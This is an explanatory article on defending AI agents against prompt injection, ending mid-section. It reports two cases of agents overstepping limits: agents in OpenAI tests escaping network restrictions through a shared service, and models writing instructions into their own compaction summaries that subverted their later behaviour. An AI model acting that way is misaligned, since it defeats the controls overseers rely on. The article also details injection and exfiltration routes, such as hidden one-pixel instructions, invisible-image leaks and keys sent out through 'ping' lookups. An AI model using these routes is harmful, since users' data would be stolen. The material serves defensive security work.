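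An input classifier is a second model, usually much smaller than the main one, that reads each incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Developers train it on known attacks and harmless text, and a customer can add one to any assistant without changing the main model. Google lists classifiers as one of five layers of protection it added to Gemini, alongside measures such as asking the user to confirm an action.

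### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks that predate the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks.

Their automated attacks all ran the same kind of loop. A program proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to produce the next candidates. One version used the model's gradients, another trained a language model to write better attacks through reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite the most successful candidates, much as breeders select plants. The team also ran an online competition with over 500 people. The results for four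 of the defences were:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Close to 0% | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Sandwiching failed because the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help when the attacker's task appears to be part of that request. Attacks on the defences that rely on training mostly imitated a system prompt, which the models obeyed even when it appeared in the data section.

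Classifiers did little better. Adaptive attacks got past PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either, although Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Human attackers were the most successful. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, they collectively beat all of them, while the automated search beat 69%. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against a person with enough time.

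The tests gave attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts, and the automated search could see how confident each detector was. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see this, but they can often open an account with the same commercial assistant and test attacks there. The detectors' success against old attacks hardly predicted their success against new ones, which matters more than the exact percentages.

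### Success rates in 2026

Nasr and colleagues also pointed to a remedy from research on image classifiers. Generating new attacks throughout training helped protect the classifiers, whereas training on a fixed set never gave lasting protection. Google DeepMind (2025) moved in this direction by fine-tuning Gemini on injections that an automated attacker wrote. According to SecurityWeek, one adaptive attack in an email test succeeded 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0.

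OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct ones. Direct attacks are probably easier to resist because the operator always outranks the user, whereas an instruction in a document may or may not be part of what the user wants. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the indirect rate for Astra as 0.21%, about one eighteenth of Sol's. These figures may understate the risk, since OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist injections.

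Tests from outside the companies show large improvements too. Gray Swan, a security company, collects attacks from public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. PromptArmor, another security company, builds attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The table combines results from the Astra system card, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*:

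| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 31.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 91.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 33.3% |

Astra improved on Sol by a factor of three or four in both tests, so the progress doesn't come only from OpenAI training for its own test. The best models are far ahead of the rest, which makes the choice of model an important security decision. Newer versions aren't always safer, though, as the two Kimi models show. The order among the leaders is uncertain. Opus 5 did better than Astra in Gray Swan's tests and slightly worse in PromptArmor's, where the difference is well within the margin of error. Gray Swan's figures for Astra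 come from 1,810 attacks that people wrote for earlier contests, so nobody adapted them to Astra.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks broke the model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100, so some cases evidently resist almost every attempt while others fail after a few, as with the rare-string backdoor.

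The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Attacks on Opus 5 have since failed in all 129 browser scenarios tested, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios.

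Injections that rarely succeed can still hijack some assistants because sending many of them takes little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. At Astra's average rate of 0.21%, that email would hijack about two assistants, and an attacker who had tested it first could expect to hijack more.

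### Why wording alone cannot settle the matter

Better training will probably lower these rates further, but no training can make a filter that reads only the text fully reliable, because whether the assistant should follow an instruction also depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for. Suppose an email asks the reader to send the March invoices to a new address. If the firm's bookkeeper wrote it, and the user told the assistant to deal with the bookkeeper's requests, the assistant should send the invoices. If a stranger wrote the same email, sending them would leak the firm's accounts. Sending them would also be wrong if the bookkeeper wrote the email but the user had asked only for a summary.

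A filter that sees only the words must treat all these cases alike. Let $a$ be the share of emails with this wording that are attacks, and $b$ the share that the filter blocks. It makes a mistake whenever it passes an attack or blocks a legitimate request, so its error rate is

$$a(1-b)+(1-a)b \ \ge\ \min(a,\,1-a)$$

If one such email in five is an attack, the filter makes the fewest errors by letting them all through, and it is still wrong 20% of the time. Blocking them all would stop four legitimate requests for every attack.

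For many crude injections, $a$ is close to 1 and a filter works well. Attackers therefore have good reason to write text that an honest colleague might also write. Many of the texts that evaded the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests were of this kind, including one that read like a routine note about office procedure. Similarly, David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

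A filter can do better if it also takes into account who sent the text and what the user asked for. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the material. If the agent tries to take the same action again, the material must have prompted it. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the attacker's text could make the agent behave differently in the two runs.

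Users often want a model to follow instructions in data, for example when they ask a coding agent to install a program by following its setup guide. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore all such instructions. The guide was written by a stranger, and the agent has to carry out the commands that belong to the installation and ignore any that don't. If the user's request is as vague as "sort out my inbox", even a careful human assistant might not know which emailed requests to act on. Isolation and data-flow rules avoid the need for this judgement by restricting what the agent can do after reading untrusted text.

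### How injected text persists

A filter that checks incoming messages can also miss an injection that arrived long before the user's request. Many assistants search a store of documents before they answer. The software converts the question and every stored passage into vectors, $v_q$ and $v_d$, and adds to the prompt the passages for which

$$\cos(v_q, v_d)$$

is highest, meaning those closest in meaning to the question. An attacker who can put a document in the store writes one that closely matches a question somebody is likely to ask, and includes an instruction. The document does nothing until someone asks, perhaps months later. In this respect it resembles a backdoor with a topic as its trigger, except that the firm can remove it by deleting the document.

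Attackers can also inject text through records that few people think of as documents. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three vulnerabilities in Google's Gemini assistants, all since fixed. In one, injected text reached Gemini through the data it used to personalise searches, and in another, through the logs that Gemini Cloud Assist reads. Logs often record whatever a visitor sends to a server, so a stranger may be able to write to them without an account.

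An agent's own notes are harder still to check. When an agent is about to run out of room for text, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that, a step called compaction. Willison highlights a report from OpenAI that some of its models, during training, wrote instructions into these summaries that subverted their own later behaviour. No outside attacker was involved, but an injected instruction could also end up in a summary. Once the agent has restated a web page's instruction there, it may no longer be labelled as coming from an outside source, and a filter that checks web pages won't check it again.

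The effect of injected text can outlast even the agent's memory if a developer trains a new model on recordings of the agent's sessions. The recordings that trained student models to leak data were poisoned by injections on web pages. Deleting the page after that training does not remove the behaviour, which is in the new model's weights.

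## The argument for securing the whole system

A firm that can't detect poisoning in a model or a prompt injection in an email can still limit the damage. If its AI office assistant has no permission to email outsiders, neither attack can make it send them the firm's accounts.

### Premises and conclusion

The general argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can certify that a model's training data, or the text it reads in use, is clean.
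2. Nobody can verify that a model will behave well on every possible input.
3. Many serious harms require an action, such as running a command or sending a message.
4. A model acts only through ordinary software, which can enforce rules.

The conclusion is that developers should put the rules in that software, so that the rules hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. This recommendation also depends on the assumption that the rules' drawbacks are smaller than the harm they prevent. Much of the disagreement is about how large those drawbacks are.

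Evidence supports the claim that nobody can certify the data. A few thousand web comments could put enough poisoned documents into the training data to create a simple backdoor, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them to prevent it. When a deployed model reads an email, the same text can be an attack or a legitimate request. This evidence concerns open sources, though, and a model that reads only forms filled in by the firm's own staff has much cleaner input.

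The claim about verification has been proved mathematically for cases where the attacker writes the model's weights. In other cases, it rests on how many tests it would take to find a rare trigger. Testing can still show that a model rarely misbehaves on inputs like the ones tested.

The claim that serious harms require an action is true of only some attacks. Hu and colleagues rely on it when they point out that a backdoored agent must eventually execute a particular command, whatever the trigger was, so a developer can check commands without knowing the trigger. But a model can give a patient false medical advice without using any tools, and permission rules can't prevent that. Against harms caused by text alone, developers depend on clean data, training and checks on what the model writes.

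The software that displays a model's text can also turn that text into an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. An injection planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory. The model's later answers included an invisible image whose web address contained the user's conversation. The app fetched the image automatically, which sent the conversation to the attacker's server. Any list of what an agent can do has to include the steps its software takes automatically.

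Whether software can enforce useful rules depends largely on how the system is designed. If an assistant sends email through a dedicated tool, a rule can check the recipient's address, but with an unrestricted command line, the rules have to cover every command that can send data out, and there are many. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. An injection in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the name of a computer to ping. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker.

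### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The argument is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed that nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so they proposed eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user has only the access needed for the job. For example, an assistant that summarises one person's email should be able to read that mailbox, but not to send anything or open anyone else's mailbox.

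Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand likewise warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

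Saltzer and Schroeder also advised listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If the list of allowed actions leaves out a legitimate one, somebody soon complains, but nobody may notice a dangerous action missing from a list of forbidden ones until an attacker uses it. A filter that blocks suspicious emails has the same weakness as a list of forbidden actions, since it lets through any malicious email it fails to recognise.

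The term "confused deputy" comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

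Hardy explains why checking file names wouldn't have fixed this. The directory held other sensitive files, its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and some users had good reasons to write there. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file and write debugging output only with a ticket from the user, so a user without a ticket for the billing file couldn't direct the output there.

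An office assistant similarly combines the user's authority with requests from whoever wrote the emails, but it is harder to secure than the compiler. Hardy's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could attach the right ticket to each. A language model processes the user's words and the emails together, and nobody can reliably tell from its output whose request it is carrying out. Software therefore has to limit the assistant's authority based on what the assistant has read.

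David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't open the accounts.

The rule would also prevent a lot of useful work. The user couldn't ask the assistant to read a supplier's invoice and enter it in the accounts, because the supplier has no access to them. The Record reports that the proposal's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* accepts a similar limit by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Least privilege takes almost nothing away from an assistant that only summarises, but it could remove most of the reason for having one that manages somebody's inbox.

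### What repeated attempts change

Suppose an injection succeeds 1% of the time. If the attacker makes $n$ independent attempts, each with success probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

for 500 attempts. Better training lowers $p$, but it has to lower it a long way:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts |
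|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 0.002% | 1.0% |

If the assistant has no way to send email outside the firm, an injection can't make it do so on the first attempt or the 500th. The attacker could still make the assistant write a misleading summary, or find another route out, as with "ping". Unlike an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, a gap in the rules works every time for an attacker who finds it, until somebody closes it.

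Independence is an assumption, and real attempts often break it. Some assistants may resist an attack every time while others nearly always give in. Let $P$ be the success rate for a particular assistant and $p$ the average over all of them. Then the average chance of at least one success satisfies

$$E\left[1-(1-P)^n\right] \le 1-(1-p)^n$$

In the extreme case, 1% of assistants always obey and the rest never do, so 500 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once. With the same 1% average, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts can be anywhere from 1% to 99.3%.

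The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average attack success rate across five harmful tasks of 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%.

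Attackers who learn from their failures break the independence assumption in the other direction, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same model, the attack success rate on a set of office tasks rose from 11% to 81%. However, the average number of victims of a mass email doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent.

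### Who recommends system-level defences

David C wants designers to rely more on safeguards that don't involve a language model and that limit what the system can do. Designers should assume that an attacker who controls the model can use every tool it has. He says that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. It also recommends injection filters and training on simulated attacks, as layers of defence alongside others.

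NIST's position is less definite. In January 2026, its AI centre, CAISI, asked industry how to secure agents against hijacking and backdoors, according to MeriTalk. CAISI's reports on hijacking mostly measure the problem and recommend better tests, and they don't rank limits on permissions above training as a defence. NIST's general guidance on network security is closer to the argument for securing the whole system. As TechInformed summarises it, systems should not grant trust merely because of where a device is on the network or who owns it, and should check authorisation before giving access.

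Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, and Barath Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that prompt injection is an architectural problem because a language model does not separate privileges. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they write: "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries." *The Promptware Kill Chain*, on Schneier's website, treats injection as the first step of a longer attack. On that view, a defender who misses the injection may still stop a later step.

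Hu and colleagues reach the same recommendation from research on poisoning. They call checking actions after deployment the more practical defence, because it is hard to filter out either the poison or an ordinary file path that acts as a trigger. They suggest restricted environments, minimal permissions, approved lists of commands and human confirmation for risky operations. They also suggest a model-level defence, using classifiers to judge each action.

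This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of organisations suggests. David C works for one of the agencies that wrote the joint guidance, and his post links to the adaptive-attack study by Nasr and colleagues, which others in the field also rely on. None of these statements measures how much harm permission rules prevent in ordinary use.

### The case for training the model

Developers who put most of their effort into training have a good case too. OpenAI's results show that training can protect a model against unfamiliar kinds of attack, and success rates for indirect injection have fallen quickly. A resistant model also protects everyone who uses it, including small firms that would never write a permission rule. It can handle cases that a fixed rule can't, such as deciding which commands in a setup guide belong to the installation. Training is also one of the few defences that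 can reduce harms that consist only of text.

A large public competition provides independent support. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common. An attacker therefore can't count on an attack developed on a weak model to work on a strong one.

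Robustness also gives other controls more time to work. David C advises logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of alerting the operator, who then blocks the attacker. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $d=5\%$, about 17% of such attackers succeed against a model that fails on 1% of attempts. If training cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, about 2% succeed. Without any monitoring, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed against either model. These numbers are illustrative. An attacker who practises on a private account may never alert the operator.

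This is a strong case for training, but it doesn't show that training is enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences, and objects only to relying on the models alone. The large developers already combine training with other defences. Claude Code, for example, has permission rules and an optional restricted environment. The two sides still differ mainly over how much usefulness to give up for firm limits.

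### Rules that match what people want

Enforcing an agent's permissions in software doesn't help if the permissions themselves are wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. A dishonest employee asks it to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which its permissions allow. The mistake was to give an agent that installs updates write access to the logs.

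Correct rules are harder to write for agents than for ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent gets a new task with every request. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that an agent's real authorisation is often implicit in the operator's instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. Securing the computer the agent runs on doesn't establish what it is authorised to do.

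In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a correct translation of the user's wishes into written rules would have to allow exactly the actions the user would allow, in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this fully, because a wish such as "don't share anything sensitive" doesn't define "sensitive". A second language model could write rules for each task, but it might misunderstand the request, or an attacker might mislead it.

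A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by writing broad rules that forbid certain outcomes outright. A rule against emailing addresses outside the firm, for example, doesn't require software to judge whether a message is sensitive. The rule will block some harmless messages and won't stop a leak to the wrong colleague, but people can understand it and test whether the software enforces it. A tightened rule also still blocks everything it blocked before, whereas retraining can make a model more vulnerable to attacks it used to resist.

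More capable models could also find ways around the software itself. In one recent incident, agents in OpenAI's internal tests escaped their network restrictions through a shared service that could make outside connections for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply complete mediation and least privilege, since the restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not what the shared service could do on their behalf. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it means the rules have to cover every service an agent can reach, and large general-purpose services are hard to check.

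## System designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

Designers cannot list every possible attack on a large system, so they have looked for rules that work without such a list. The simplest rules restrict which abilities an agent can have at the same time. More complex designs let the agent keep its abilities but control which data can influence each action.

### Abilities that are dangerous together

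Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An office assistant that reads and sends email meets all three of Willison's conditions, so a stranger can email it instructions to fetch private information and send it to them. Loading an image or offering the user a link also meets the third condition. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app used image loading.

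PromptArmor demonstrated the full combination in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, as Willison reported in 2025. A web page that looked like a guide for programmers contained an instruction in one-pixel type. The instruction could make Google's Gemini model collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then use a browser to send them to a malicious site.

Willison says companies usually fix such flaws by closing the route through which data could leave. This doesn't help users who connect tools from several suppliers themselves, since any new tool may open another route. He advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

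Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Willison's conditions describe data theft, while Meta's also cover harmful actions such as deleting files. Meta also allows all three properties if a person or another reliable check approves the agent's actions. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders or sending only to trusted recipients.

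In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of state changes but soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (changing state or communicating externally) as safe. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a firm's website could publish whatever a commenter told it to, without seeing any private data. Meta could call the website a sensitive system (B), but then most things worth changing would count as sensitive, and an agent could rarely have A and C without B.

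Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session. It might browse the web without any private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used computer-checked proofs to work out when such switches are safe. Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection can reveal only differences in the user's data that the copy would also reveal for some input.

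According to one of the theorems, an agent is secure if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. This holds whatever the model does, provided that each injection causes single tool calls and the model doesn't use secrets to decide when to obey. The proof covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

If the agent reads a stranger's email and turns off sending one step later, an injected instruction can make it send out anything already in its memory during that step. Meta's switch is therefore safe only if the agent has no private data from earlier sessions when it starts browsing.

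These rules are easy to explain and enforce, but they also stop an assistant from reading an email and then replying to it. Under Dongol's definition, this isn't a failure, because the imaginary copy loses its tools too. An agent that can do nothing is perfectly secure by this definition, so a developer has to measure task completion separately.

### Choosing the steps before reading the data

An agent can safely do more after reading untrusted text if that text can't influence what the agent does next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Each pattern limits what an injection can achieve by giving up some of the agent's flexibility, and none is meant to secure an agent that can do anything.

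| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge the attacker's own document |
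| Dual model | One model plans and has tools, while another reads untrusted text and has none | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply |

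Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, John Doe. With plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. A malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient or open another file, but it can replace the whole message with something false.

Map-reduce restricts the attacker even further. To collect this month's invoices, the assistant has a separate model check each file and return only whether it is an invoice. An injected instruction could get a malicious file included, but its author could have achieved the same thing by sending a real invoice. The pattern works well here because each result is a simple yes or no. It would be much less useful for a task that needs a written summary of each file.

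### CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. The planning (or "privileged") model never receives untrusted text. When a task requires information from an email, the planning model sends a request to a second, "quarantined" model, and ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as `$VAR`. The planning model can use that name in a tool call without receiving the value, which the software fills in when the call runs.

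This keeps injected instructions away from the model that chooses the actions, but the stored value could still be false or confidential. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this with CaMeL, which adds information-flow control to the dual-model pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
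2. An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools does it and returns a value.
4. The interpreter attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. The record tracks where the value came from and who is allowed to see it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks these records and allows or blocks the call.

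Suppose a user asks the assistant to "send the report to the address in Bob's email". The planner might write:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
report  = open_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter records the following:

| Value | Source | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Bob's message | The user and Bob |
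| `address` | Bob's message, by way of the quarantined model | The user and Bob |
| `report` | The firm's files | The firm's staff |

Now suppose Bob's email includes text he copied from a malicious website, containing the attacker's address and an instruction to send the accounts as well. Even if the quarantined model follows the text completely, its output can only become the value of `address`. The program has no line that opens the accounts, and the quarantined model can't add one. The injection can therefore change where the report goes, but not which file the assistant sends or what else it does.

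The policy then decides whether the report can go to that address. A sensible policy would allow the email only if the recipient is allowed to see the attachment, so it would stop a confidential report from going to an outsider. If the injection supplied another employee's address, the policy would let the email through and the report would reach the wrong person. The policy would also block a legitimate request if Bob really did want the report sent to an outside accountant. The user would have to decide whether an unfamiliar address was genuine.

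CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program and that every tool call satisfies the policies. This protects the user only if the policies and records are correct and the user's request contains no injected instructions. Users sometimes paste in text they found elsewhere, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies trust in the initial request as a gap in the design. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has poisoned the planner.

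### Leaks through the choice of steps

A program can also leak a secret without sending it. In one of Dongol's examples, the quarantined model has access to the user's private notes when it answers a question about an outsider's message. The program sends the outsider a 1 if the answer is yes and a 0 if it is no. Both numbers are public, so the policy allows either message. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, for example by telling the model to say yes only if they mention a merger, and the outsider then learns whether they do.

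CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent this by also labeling each value with the conditions that led the program to use it, so the 1 and the 0 would both count as private. Dongol hasn't yet checked whether the strict mode works. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that even strong controls on data can leave timing channels, where an observer learns something from how long a step takes.

One such answer reveals very little, but some tasks need programs with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The planner has to write its program before seeing the computer's state, so it must prepare for many possibilities. The average plan had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on the AgentDojo benchmark.

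A model's answer decided 24.2 of those branches, compared with 1.9 on AgentDojo. An attacker who controls part of what the agent sees still can't add new steps, but could influence which of the prepared steps it takes. Twenty yes-or-no branches affected by private data would be enough to leak a six-digit code if an outsider could see the result of each.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and doesn't need the whole program in advance. Meanwhile, software tracks what has influenced the planner.

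Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label $i$ is either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). The confidentiality label can be simply public or secret, but a more useful version is the set $R$ of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

$$(i_1,R_1)\sqcup(i_2,R_2)=(i_1\sqcup i_2,\ R_1\cap R_2)$$

where $i_1\sqcup i_2$ is $T$ only if both pieces are trusted. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Carl may read a trusted calendar, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read an untrusted email. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Ben and Carl may read it.

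The planner's conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. FIDES checks this label and those of the data in each tool call against two main policies. An action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, requires trusted data. A message can go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can require both policies for the same tool, or allow a message that satisfies either one.

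In a simple agent, one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later transfer. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable, as in the dual-model pattern, and showing the planner only the variable's name. It hides only data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planner still sees everything else. The planner can open the variable if it needs to, but the conversation then takes on the email's label.

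FIDES can also limit how much a quarantined model's answer reveals. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner gets a yes-or-no answer about whether there is one. If there is, it has the quarantined model extract the details into a hidden variable and passes that variable to the calendar. A policy can allow this because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, although an attacker can still create a false meeting.

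For the request about Bob's email, a developer could require the recipient's address to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the message. FIDES would then block sending the report to any address taken from Bob's email, even a genuine one.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES stops forbidden direct flows, in which secret data itself ends up somewhere it shouldn't. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the order or timing of tool calls, or from the size of network messages. Preventing these leaks would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

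### What the guarantees cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They ran each agent with and without policy checks and manually removed attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. The percentages are tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
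| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four groups of tasks, completion fell sharply, from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with checks. FIDES still did 8 points better than the basic agent with the same checks. Its lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger model that was better at working with variables. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo for designs like FIDES and CaMeL, somewhat less than these GPT-4o results suggest.

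Hiding untrusted text stopped most attacks even without the policies. The other 21 succeeded because the planner could still open a variable and act on what it read.

Many of the lost tasks require what the policies forbid. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on untrusted data that the planner has to process, such as a file of payment instructions. The software can't determine whether the user would want the agent to follow those instructions, so it blocks the payment.

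The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark uses, and a developer with a real mailbox has no list of those fields. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent couldn't see the payment descriptions, but it could see the amounts, which were labelled as trusted. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. Outside the benchmark, that label would be wrong, because a stranger who sends somebody money chooses the amount.

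### Fewer interruptions instead of more completed tasks

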